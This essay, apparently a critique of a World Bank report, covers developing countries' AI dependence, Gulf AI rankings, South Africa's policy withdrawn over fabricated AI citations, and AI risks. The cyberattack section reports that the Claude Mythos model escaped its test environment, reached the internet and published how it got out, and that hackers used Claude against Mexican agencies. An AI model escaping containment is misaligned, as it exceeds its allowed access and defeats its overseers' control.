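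## Dependence on foreign AI, and where the UAE and Saudi Arabia stand

Developing countries rely on foreign companies for the most advanced chips, data centers and AI models, and few can change that soon. The World Bank advises them to buy from several countries, use open-weight models and share computing power with their neighbors. It rejects full "AI sovereignty", in which a country builds and controls its entire AI supply chain, because it is expensive and unlikely to work. The Bank's advice is sound for most countries, but it assumes that they can switch suppliers when they need to.

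The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can afford to build much more of their own AI. Both countries do well on several measures in the Bank's report. The report contains no overall ranking of countries, although newspapers in both have presented it as ranking them highly.

### The supply chain, layer by layer

| Layer | Who controls it | Where developing countries take part |
|---|---|---|
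| Minerals | China, especially in processing | Mining, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea |
| Chips | Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Assembly, testing and simpler chips, as in Malaysia |
| Data centers | Mostly American and Chinese cloud companies | Hosting centers that foreign companies own |
| Models | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Adapting open models, plus a few national models |
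| Applications | Developers in many countries | Building tools for local users |

China is itself a developing country by the Bank's definition, so the dependence in question is mainly that of the others.

In 2025, China produced 99 percent of the world's gallium, which makes chips faster and more efficient, and mined 69 percent of its rare earths. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52 percent of the tantalum that goes into chip components. But mining gives a country little bargaining power if it has to send the ore abroad for processing. Gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves, but it sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite to China in 2022. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 to encourage companies to process it at home. Such a ban reduces export income immediately and pays off only if companies build refineries.

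Chips are the hardest layer to enter. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that train AI models. Taiwan's TSMC leads in making them, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, which cost $220 million or more each. Machines for making older kinds of chips, which are used in cars and appliances as well as AI hardware, cost $5 million to $90 million. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and making such chips before a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched a more advanced design in August 2025. This only partly reduces Malaysia's dependence, because a country that designs a chip still needs a factory to make it.

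Developing countries also supply between a third and half of world exports of AI-enabling goods, such as electronics and data center equipment. Exports are a poor measure of control, because much of the value of a server assembled in Mexico may come from an imported chip.

#### $775 billion in one year

Data centers cost so much that few companies own the largest ones. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to make capital investments of $775 billion in 2026. The Bank compares this sum with countries' gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025.

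| Economy or companies | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,280 |
| Indonesia | 1,446 |
| **Five American companies' investment** | **775** |
| Argentina | 681 |
| Thailand | 577 |
| UAE | 572 |
| Bangladesh | 458 |
| South Africa | 427 |

People consume most of what a country produces in a year (its GDP), so a fairer comparison is with what the country invests. Brazil's total investment, including roads, factories and houses, is roughly 17 percent of its GDP, or about $390 billion a year. The five companies plan to spend twice that. Some of their money will go on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but no developing country except China could invest nearly as much.

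Developing countries attract about 40 percent of new foreign investment projects in data centers. Some offer generous incentives to win them. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. A local data center can create some jobs and make AI respond faster, but its foreign owner still decides who may use the center and at what price.

#### Models and applications

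American developers made 71 percent of the frontier models in a database that the Bank uses, and Chinese developers made less than 5 percent. The Chinese figure understates China's importance, because the database defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which excludes models that get good results with less. Among all models in the database, China's share is 24 percent.

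Applications are much more widely spread. India has more AI-related activity on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, than any high-income country except the United States. This is partly because of its large population, and activity doesn't guarantee useful products, but many Indian developers can clearly build on other people's models.

### Export controls and alliances

Suppliers' governments can also cut off access. Since 2018, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, and companies need its approval to sell them to certain buyers. China has restricted exports of rare earths and the technology to process them, and extended its controls to some foreign products with Chinese inputs. China suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026.

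Both powers also use incentives. The United States started a program in July 2025 to export complete packages of American AI hardware, software and services to its allies. China has financed networks, undersea cables and data centers abroad through its Digital Silk Road since 2015. Each new customer lets suppliers spread their costs over more buyers and makes their technical standards more common.

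The Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative from 2025, aims to secure the whole AI supply chain among friendly countries. The Bank lists 14 signatories: Australia, Finland, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia is not on the list. Of the 14, only India and the Philippines are developing countries.

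The Bank suggests that countries joined partly because they depend on the United States for defense and trade. That is plausible, though some may simply have wanted investment. The Bank's chart covers only the signatories, and comparing them with countries that didn't sign would be a better test. Many of those countries also sell a lot to the United States, including Mexico and much of the rest of Latin America, a region whose developing countries send about 45 percent of their exports to the United States.

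### Will open models last?

Open-weight models are the Bank's main answer to the risk of losing access, because a developer who has downloaded one can keep using it even if its maker goes out of business or changes its terms. The Bank warns that this opportunity may be closing. It reports the share of "notable" new models, such as those that were the best of their kind or have many users, that are open:

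| Year | Open share |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 56% |
| 2021 | 53% |
| 2022 | 45% |
| 2023 | 50% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 40% |

The share rose in 2023 and barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although the Bank describes a steady decline. The figures also include models whose licenses forbid commercial use, so start-ups can't sell products built on them.

The share of models that are open matters less than how good the best open ones are. If companies release ten good open models and 90 closed ones, the open share is only 10 percent, but a developer in Nairobi still has ten good models to choose from. It is more worrying that Meta, a major supplier of open models, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta had released its Llama models openly for years, and Latin America's Latam-GPT is built on one of them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI still offer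 open models, but countries that turn to them may just become dependent on a different foreign supplier.

An old open model is good enough for many purposes, such as a chatbot that explains how to renew a driving license. The Bank rightly worries more about fraud detection and cyberdefense, where attackers may be using newer models than the defenders.

### The case for building at home

Many governments want to own the data centers, chips or models they rely on because they fear depending too much on foreign suppliers. The Bank concedes that ownership is rational if the aim is to reduce dependence, and that it may help countries move into more valuable parts of the supply chain.

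Events in 2026 strengthened their case. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Governments outside that group had to wait until June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. Storing data domestically doesn't fully protect a country if a foreign company runs the servers, because the company's home government may be able to demand the data, for example in a serious criminal investigation.

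Building also teaches skills that renting does not. SkyeChip's engineers could draw on the experience Malaysia had gained over decades of simpler chip work. A country that always chose the cheapest supplier might never gain that experience.

The Bank has three main objections. A national data center still needs foreign chips, so it doesn't make a country independent. Data centers can also be unpopular, and residents of the Malaysian state of Johor have protested against their rapid growth. A private developer can build elsewhere, but a government that has promised a national data center has to face the protests or absorb the loss. And if every country builds its own system, each pays more because none can spread its costs over a world market.

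These objections are stronger against complete self-sufficiency, which is beyond almost every country, than against a modest national system. Export controls can stop a country from buying new chips, but the chips it already has generally keep working. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would therefore have several years to find another supplier. It wouldn't need a huge data center. A hundred AI chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 million, before electricity, buildings and staff, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer in the United States cost more than $7 billion.

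It makes sense for a country to own enough computing power to keep its tax, health and payment systems running, and to rent the rest. The Bank's advice allows this, but its broad criticism of sovereignty could discourage governments from doing it.

### Buying from several countries

The Bank's alternative depends on interoperability, the ability of different suppliers' systems to work together and replace one another. On its web page for the report, the Bank says national systems should work with multiple platforms and providers.

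A country's risk of losing access to foreign AI depends heavily on how it spreads its purchases among supplying countries. Suppose a public service needs a chip supplier, a cloud company and a model developer, and each supplying country has a 5 percent chance of cutting off access in a given year, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the service |
|---|---|
| One country supplies all three layers | 5% |
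| A different country supplies each layer | 14% |
| Each layer has two interchangeable suppliers, all from different countries | 0.7% |

Buying each of the three layers from a different country nearly triples the risk, because any one of those countries can stop the service. Having a backup for each layer nearly eliminates the risk. The Bank recommends backups in its chapter on politics, but its overview just advises governments to source AI products "from different countries", which they could easily take to mean buying each layer from a different country.

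Real suppliers aren't independent, though. An American cloud company and a European one may both use Nvidia chips that TSMC made on ASML's machines, so a shortage or an export ban could affect both at once. A Chinese supplier would be a more independent backup, but its systems may not work well with the others, and the country could face conflicting American and Chinese rules.

#### UPI and Pix as models

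The Bank wants governments to offer basic AI tools as public infrastructure, much as India and Brazil have done with payments. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and Brazil's Pix let people send money between accounts at different banks through any participating app. Companies compete to offer the apps but share the same payment system. A government could similarly provide a common connection to several AI models, so a small company could build a farming chatbot without signing a contract with each model's developer.

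Payments are much easier to standardize than AI. A payment of 500 rupees means the same thing at every bank, but two AI models can give different answers to the same question, even in the same format. A ministry that switches models therefore has to test its chatbot again, and may also have to rewrite the chatbot's instructions and repeat any fine-tuning. If that takes six months, the backup supplier is little help in an emergency. Ministries could reduce the delay by regularly testing a second model on real questions before they need it.

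A government also has less power over foreign AI developers than over banks. Brazil's central bank, which runs the Pix payment system, could require large banks to join it, but it can't require a company in California to offer its best model through a Brazilian system.

A shared system does not guarantee a competitive market either. Two foreign-owned apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, have long handled most UPI payments. Indians can easily switch to another app, which limits what the two can charge, but most have had little reason to. An AI system built like UPI might likewise protect a country from being trapped with one supplier without making local suppliers successful.

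### Sharing data centers

The Bank recommends regional data centers for countries too small to fill one of their own. The main advantage is that expensive chips spend less time idle. If five countries each need a cluster of chips for a fifth of the time, one shared cluster can do the work of five. The saving is smaller if they all need it at once, for example when schools in the same time zone open in the morning.

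Members that share a facility depend on the host country, which controls the building and its power supply. They would need to agree in advance on who gets priority during a shortage and whether courts in the host country can demand another member's data. They would also have to let some data cross borders, which many governments dislike. The Bank cites the African Union as an example of joint financing but doesn't say in its overview how well the arrangement works.

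Renting computing power from commercial cloud companies is simpler than building data centers, and it protects governments if the world builds too many. The large American companies' AI investment equals about 2 percent of US GDP in 2026, more than twice the share that telecommunications companies invested at the height of their boom around 2000. When that boom collapsed, only 2.7 percent of the fiber-optic lines were in use. A similar glut of data centers would lower the price of computing power for renters, while governments that had built their own would be left with expensive buildings and aging chips.

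### How the two Gulf states rank

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are high-income countries, so they are outside the report's main focus. Most of the figures newspapers cite come originally from Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, which the Bank quotes.

| Measure | Year | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | Not in the top 15 | 10th |
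| Net inflow of top AI authors and inventors | 2025 | 2.58, joint 4th | 3.08, 3rd |
| The same, on average | 2011–24 | About 1 | About −1 |
| Net inflow of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members | 2025 | Top five | Top five |
| ChatGPT use relative to internet users | Not given | Top 10, according to Gulf News | Not given |

#### Investment

In an endnote, the Bank lists the 15 countries with the most private AI investment. Saudi Arabia is tenth if the list is in order of investment, which agrees with Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). The United States is far ahead, with $285 billion of private investment, more than 20 times as much as China in second place. That puts China's total below about $14 billion, and Saudi Arabia's was lower still. The measure also excludes government spending, so it is a poor guide to AI spending in Saudi Arabia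 and the UAE, where the state leads much of the investment.

#### Talent

The United States ranks first in the world for its net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors, with a score of 26.0, according to an endnote in the Bank's report. The United Kingdom is second with 5.17 and Saudi Arabia third with 3.08. The UAE scored 2.58, tied with Singapore and Spain. *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, by Ata in Gulf News, gives the UAE's score correctly but incorrectly ranks the country first.

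Ata also calls the UAE's score a sharp reversal of its average for 2011 to 2024, but that average was already slightly positive. The description fits Saudi Arabia better, because its average was slightly negative.

If the 2025 scores are monthly averages, as the earlier ones are, Saudi Arabia gained about 37 of these specialists in the year and the UAE about 31. These numbers are small enough that a few large hiring decisions could change the order. The United States gained about 312, far fewer than at its peak in 2022 but more than four times as many as the two Gulf states together.

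For the wider AI workforce, the Bank lists Luxembourg, the UAE, Australia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland as having the largest inflows relative to LinkedIn membership. This measure favors small countries. It also favors the UAE because foreigners make up most of its population and employers there recruit abroad for almost every profession. The figure would be more informative if compared with inflows in another profession, such as accounting.

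#### Use and skills

Ata reports that the UAE is among the top 10 countries for ChatGPT use relative to internet users, but gives no exact rank, percentage or date. High use is plausible in a rich country with good internet access, but the Bank's estimates of ChatGPT use tend to be too high for rich countries, so the UAE's position may be somewhat inflated.

The article also mentions that the UAE has added AI to its national skills framework and appointed chief AI officers in federal bodies. These policies don't show how skilled its workers are.

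In newer rankings of 70 countries by IMD, a Swiss business school, Saudi Arabia came fourth for carrying out its national AI strategy and for companies' use of AI, and second for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD's 2026 ranking* (2026). Being aware of these risks is easier than protecting against them. IMD's rankings are unrelated to the World Bank's work.

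Saudi Arabia's minister for digital affairs sat on the advisory panel for the Bank's report, and the Bank thanks the Saudi data and AI authority for its help. There is no sign that this affected the rankings, which come from Stanford's data, but Saudi press coverage of the report is not an independent judgment of the country's progress.

### Falcon and the Gulf's data centers

The UAE's best-known AI achievement is Falcon, a family of open-weight models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi. The institute trained the first versions, released in 2023, mainly on English text and released an Arabic version in 2025, although the Bank describes Falcon as a family of models for Arabic. Because the weights are public, developers elsewhere can adapt Falcon without permission from Abu Dhabi, so the UAE's spending also benefits countries that could not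 have paid for such a model.

The Bank's overview mentions Falcon alongside Sarvam AI and InkubaLM, but that doesn't mean that it competes with the best American and Chinese models.

Both Gulf states have also planned very large data centers. In May 2025, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners, including OpenAI, announced a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi as part of a 5-gigawatt campus. That month, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company that set a target of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia moves from AI investment to implementation* (June 2026) reports that industry leaders in the kingdom no longer see access to technology as the main challenge.

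Few developing countries could copy this. The UAE's economy is only about 25 percent larger than Bangladesh's, but Bangladesh has roughly 15 times as many people to educate and care for. Both Gulf states also have plentiful energy and can recruit specialists with high salaries and long-term residence permits.

Even so, neither can build these centers without American permission. In November 2025, the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the capacity of the planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 and its partners would need many more chips to fill the rest, and the United States could refuse to license them.

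## National AI strategies and South Africa's absence from the map

According to the World Bank, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, including more than half of high-income countries but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda. The Bank gives this as an example of how the countries with the most to gain from AI might be the least prepared. But its count records only whether a government has published a document, and there is little evidence that publishing one leads to more money, wider AI use or better services.

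South Africa, the continent's largest economy, does not count as having a national AI strategy. In April 2026 its government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that some of the academic sources it cited did not exist.

### What the map counts

The Bank's map colors countries with a strategy by income group and has separate categories for those preparing one and those with none. It defines a strategy as a stand-alone, government-led framework that sets out a country's vision and action plan for AI. The Bank counted a strategy only if it could find the full text online by June 2026.

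The Bank made exceptions for Lebanon and Switzerland, counting them because they have strategies for particular sectors. Ethiopia has a national strategy but appears as "unclassified" because the Bank gave it no income group in 2025. It was classified as low-income until then, and if it still were, two of 26 low-income countries would have a national strategy.

The Bank credits the map to a 2026 study by Radu, presumably Roxana Radu of the University of Oxford. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) also counts more than 80 countries with national AI strategies, but by mid-2025. Either few governments published a strategy in the following year or the Bank applied a stricter definition. The definition clearly affects the count, since *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) puts the total at just over 60.

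Under the Bank's definitions, South Africa would not have been among the countries with a strategy even if it had not withdrawn its draft, which is the reason given in the note under the map. The public had until 10 June to comment on the draft, so the government could hardly have adopted a final version that month. The "in preparation" category, which covers everything from early consultation to near-final drafts, fits South Africa both before the withdrawal and since.

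### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on AI policy with a discussion document in April 2024. *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (Pretorius, Ongeso and Valodia, 2024) reports that some readers thought it a good first step, while others found it full of errors and unfinished thoughts. Critics also complained that it ignored the government's own draft policy on data and cloud computing.

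That August the department published the *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Framework for South Africa* (2024), which it called a first step toward a policy. According to an OECD summary, the framework has twelve pillars, including skills, infrastructure and ethics. It drew 32 submissions.

The full draft followed on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approved it for public comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which runs to 86 pages, proposed an AI ethics board, an ombudsperson, supercomputing facilities for start-ups and AI lessons from primary school onward. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft also proposed a dedicated commission and a special insurance fund.

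The department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and deliberately left much of its wording open. The draft scheduled the policy's completion for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft was published. The department planned to secure funding for the new institutions only in the following financial year.

On 16 April, before anyone had questioned the draft's sources, the investor Stafford Masie attacked it in an open letter to the minister, *South Africa's AI moment is now* (Masie, 2026).

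#### How the false references got in

On 24 April, an organization called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft AI policy. The next day, News24 reported that the draft cited fictitious sources, and Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that at least six of the 67 references were false. That is about 9 percent, slightly below the "at least 10%" given by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

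Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from the government news agency SAnews. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

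The African National Congress (ANC), a rival of Malatsi's party, blamed him personally. Its *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued by ANC members on communications policy, condemned the "institutional embarrassment" he had caused. The national science academy, ASSAf (2026), was more constructive and called the withdrawal an opportunity to add more scientific rigor and expert oversight.

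At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish. Her testimony did not establish whether the false references were already in the Chilean text or ChatGPT invented them during translation or editing. ITWeb reported that the committee was not satisfied with the department's presentation.

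Neither account explains why nobody noticed. An official with a search engine could have checked 67 references in a day or two, and the draft passed through several stages of review before Cabinet approved it. Malatsi later said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," which Whitehead (2026) used as his headline.

#### The redraft

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a notice in the official gazette formalised it on 12 June (ITWeb, 2026). Malatsi appointed seven outside experts, led by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the new version. They are unpaid and only advise, so the department still writes the policy. When asked at the hearing whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

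In July the government decided to issue guidelines and let individual sectors write their own strategies, according to van Rooyen's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026). The withdrawn draft also limited national policy to core principles and called for sector strategies, so the change is less radical than the title suggests. If the sectors do publish their own strategies, South Africa could qualify for the map the same way Lebanon and Switzerland did.

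The timetable has slipped. In May the department planned to take the new draft to Cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September Malatsi promised only that it would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March, according to Daily Maverick's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). Public comment will follow. The drafting team was working to a 30 November deadline, as van Rooyen reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

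TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in late November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI law. Two days later, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026) quoted Rosman's forecast of heavy job losses, which he said the policy could not yet fully address.

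### Rwanda's strategy and South Africa's industry

Rwanda's government approved its AI policy in 2023, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa's AI dilemma*. The OECD dates the policy to 2022, probably because the government wrote it that year. In *The National AI Policy of Rwanda*, the government promised to fund AI research and teaching at universities, adapt the school curriculum from primary level and create a "Teacher Corps" to support lessons in AI and data. The government also wants to make Rwanda a regional hub where students and professionals can take part in exchanges more easily.

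Some of this is under way. The World Bank reports that Rwanda is introducing AI-awareness modules in secondary schools. A research center for internet-connected devices now hosts an AI lab that works on health, farming and the environment, according to the International Science Council (2026). The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body, funded the lab, so it is weak evidence that the policy led Rwanda to spend more of its own money. The national statistics institute has also included AI in its strategy for 2024 to 2029, but a strategy doesn't show that work has started.

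The United Nations Development Programme's *Policy Brief Assessment of Rwanda's potential in AI and innovation* (2026) describes Rwanda as "building a foundation" for AI, which suggests that most results are still to come. Some of the activity might also have happened without an AI policy, since Rwanda was attracting technology projects, such as medical deliveries by drone, years before it had one.

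South Africa has a much larger technology sector than Rwanda. Together with Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya, it accounted for 92 percent of Africa's technology investment in about 2024, according to the Institute for Security Studies, although they have less than a third of the continent's people. South Africans also seem to use AI a lot, though the poll figure of 72 percent is probably too high.

Rwanda's economy is far smaller than South Africa's, so the comparison can't show that Rwanda's policy failed. But it does show that an investor would learn little about a country's technology sector from whether the country appears on the map.

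### Does a published strategy predict anything?

Countries with strategies use more AI on average, but they are also richer, and rich countries use more AI for many other reasons. To find out whether strategies help, researchers would have to compare countries with similar incomes and check whether AI use grew faster in those that published a strategy. Even then, the strategy might not be the cause, because governments may publish one when interest in AI is already rising. The Bank offers no such comparison with its map. Rankings of AI "readiness" are no substitute, because in some of them having a strategy raises a country's score.

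Existing studies mostly compare the strategy documents themselves. Radu analyzed 25 strategies and found that some include extensive subsidies, tax credits and purchasing rules to help small firms adopt AI, while others only mention such measures. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* examines how well governments match their goals to policy instruments. This is a sensible first check because a goal without an instrument is unlikely to be met, but a government can also list an instrument and never fund it.

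Governments have reasons to publish an AI strategy whether or not they have money for it, and a finance ministry that won't pay for a data center may still approve a strategy. In its 2024 continental AI strategy, the African Union called on its members to act. The World Bank has a handbook to help governments develop a national approach, according to SME Finance Forum's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

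South Africa's case supports the view that the count measures whether governments have adopted strategy documents, not what they can do. If nobody had checked the references and Cabinet had later adopted the final text, the country would have met the Bank's definition and appeared on the map, even though the department had not yet secured funding and, by its minister's own account, lacked expertise.

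Still, a strategy can be useful because it tells companies what a government intends and gives voters and members of parliament commitments they can hold ministers to. Outsiders caught the false references in South Africa's draft because the department published it. A government that had started buying AI without publishing a plan would have been much harder to check.

A more informative map would show which strategies have a budget, an official in charge and a public record of progress. The business school IMD at least ranks countries on how well they carry out their strategies. For a low-income country with few officials, a funded two-page plan to digitize clinic records could be more useful than an 86-page policy.

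### Getting ministries to work together

Even a funded strategy can fail if ministries don't cooperate. The World Bank calls bureaucratic fragmentation the "central obstacle" to effective AI policy. AI affects nearly every ministry, but each has its own budget and data. An official who shares data with another ministry does extra work, and the other ministry gets the credit.

The Bank's solution has two layers. A central body sets the direction, common standards and shared infrastructure, and ministries and regulators then apply them in their own fields. The central body can take several forms:

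| Central body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| President's or prime minister's office | Can settle disputes between ministries | Attention may move elsewhere |
| Lead ministry or agency | Technical knowledge and continuity | Little authority over other ministries |
| Council of ministers or senior officials | Cheap, and ministries keep their autonomy | Slow, with no staff to carry out decisions |

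Egypt created a national AI council in 2019, chaired by its communications minister, and relies mostly on existing regulators to apply the rules. Those regulators are still catching up, since the country's data protection center started work only in late 2025. Singapore has no single AI regulator either, but it has added an AI safety institute and a foundation for testing tools. In Bangladesh, a draft policy would put a new data authority in charge, but none of the planned bodies is operating. Ministries there already use AI in farming, health and citizen services, building on more than a decade of digital government. Their progress is another sign that a country without a strategy isn't necessarily unprepared.

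Some governments also set up a dedicated AI agency. The Bank writes that this largely tracks income, but its figures are less tidy:

| Country income group | Countries in sample | Share with an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10% |
| Lower-middle | 38 | 29% |
| Upper-middle | 49 | 24% |
| High | 69 | 39% |

Lower-middle-income countries are slightly more likely to have an agency than upper-middle-income ones. Only two low-income countries have one, and since Rwanda is the only low-income country with a strategy, at least one of the two has an agency without a strategy. The Bank warns of "AI-washing", in which a government creates an institution to "do AI" without giving it enough resources to change anything, and the same warning applies to strategies.

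South Africa shows the weakness of relying on a lead ministry. The communications department acknowledged in its draft that other departments would have to carry out the proposals, and it has no power to command them. Letting sectors write their own strategies may give those departments more reason to cooperate, but a bank and a hospital could then face different rules for similar software. Someone above the communications minister would have to settle such conflicts.

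The Bank's advice on coordination is plausible, but it rests largely on the Bank's earlier publications and on descriptions of which bodies exist in these three countries and who chairs them. The descriptions don't show whether Egyptian ministries share more data than they did before 2019, or whether Singapore's arrangement would work in a country with far fewer trained officials.

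## Risks and regulation

AI makes it cheaper to watch citizens, spread falsehoods and break into computers. Many developing countries are especially vulnerable because their courts are weak and they have few fact-checkers or cybersecurity experts. The World Bank advises their governments to start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, write new rules only where gaps remain, and keep those rules compatible with other countries'. This approach is practical for small regulators, although it gives AI companies a lot of influence. The foreword also advises developing countries to let rich countries deal with the question of whether AI will doom humanity, but that advice is much harder to defend.

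### Surveillance

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import AI surveillance, such as facial recognition, especially after political unrest. The Bank adds that the technology then suppresses later unrest, citing *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, in chapter 6. *AI-tocracy* examined purchases by local authorities within China, so it is weak evidence of the effect of imported cameras in a country whose police are less able to act on the footage.

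At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some were rich democracies, so using the technology is not in itself a sign of repression. Whether anyone can challenge its results matters more.

Even an accurate facial recognition system raises many false alarms when it searches a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 200,000 people a day, 20 of whom are on a police watch list. If the software recognizes 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else, it finds 18 wanted people and flags about 200 innocent ones. Those 200 have some protection where courts are independent, but elsewhere the police may simply arrest them.

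Governments can also repurpose a system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone tracking it had developed for counterterrorism to find people who might have caught the virus. Opponents challenged this in court, which many people in autocracies could not have done.

AI can also help citizens watch their governments. In Ukraine, the anti-corruption group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to flag suspicious public contracts and passes citizens' complaints to regulators and the police. The Bank reports that DOZORRO has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017 and helped save billions of dollars, but does not explain in chapter 6 how the savings were measured. DOZORRO also depends on Ukraine's electronic procurement system, ProZorro, which makes the contracts public, so a country that keeps its contracts secret can't expect the same result from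 the software.

### Disinformation

By 2023, people had used generative AI to influence public debate in at least 16 countries. At least 47 governments had deployed commentators to manipulate online discussion, so a government that promises to fight disinformation may also be producing it.

Africa had 66 active fact-checking organizations in 2025, or one for every 23 million people. Europe had 139, or one for every 5.4 million. The comparison is rough because the organizations vary in size, and it probably understates Africa's shortage because the continent has so many languages.

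Meta moderates content in only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Moderation software trained mainly on English makes more mistakes in languages such as Amharic and Burmese, both missing hate speech and removing legitimate posts. Convincing fakes also let corrupt officials dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated.

In a South African trial, people who regularly received fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months got better at recognizing new misinformation, especially if researchers paid them to read the messages. The Bank's overview calls these fact-checks "AI-enabled" and presents them as a benefit of generative AI, but chapter 6 describes the same trial without mentioning AI. The trial is good evidence for fact-checking, but not for using AI to do it. A national program would also need a way to get people to read the messages without paying them.

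Accurate information can backfire. In Mexico, researchers told voters how their local governments had performed during the pandemic, and unfavorable figures on cases and deaths raised the incumbents' share of the vote. Adding a short message against polarization reversed this effect.

### Cyberattacks

In 2022, hackers locked data at several Costa Rican ministries and demanded a ransom, and the government declared a national emergency. The Bank uses the attack to show how badly hackers can damage an economy, but it took place months before ChatGPT's release, so it is not an example of the risk that AI adds.

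Two later attacks are better examples. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. In 2026, Amazon's researchers found that hackers had used widely available AI tools to breach 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

The Bank also discusses Claude Mythos, the model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Mythos reportedly found and exploited unknown flaws in every major web browser tested and in Linux, the open-source software that underlies much of modern computing. During testing, it escaped its test environment, reached the internet and published details of how it got out. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about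 seven months ahead of trend, but said it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found flaws in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where to look. A ministry that runs old software and has nobody to update it may therefore become less safe as other organizations find and fix more flaws. Only six low-income countries have a team in the main international network of computer emergency response teams.

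### The Bank's sequence for regulation

| Step | What a government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Encourages companies to follow industry guidelines on testing, audits and risk | A standard for assessing an AI system's impact |
| Existing laws | Applies laws on privacy, cybercrime or consumer protection | Senegal's limits on facial recognition at work |
| New rules | Fills the gaps that remain | Mexico's 2024 law requiring digital platforms to tell workers when algorithms make decisions |
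| International compatibility | Avoids rules that conflict with other countries' | Shared guidance in Southeast Asia |

The Bank recommends this approach because regulators are small and the technology changes fast. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Technical experts can revise a standard much faster than a parliament can amend a law. A company that follows an international standard can also sell in several countries without redesigning its product for each one.

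The European Union's experience supports some caution about new laws. It adopted its AI Act in 2024 but has postponed most obligations for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Kazakhstan and Viet Nam passed laws with similar tiers of risk before anyone could tell how well the European law works.

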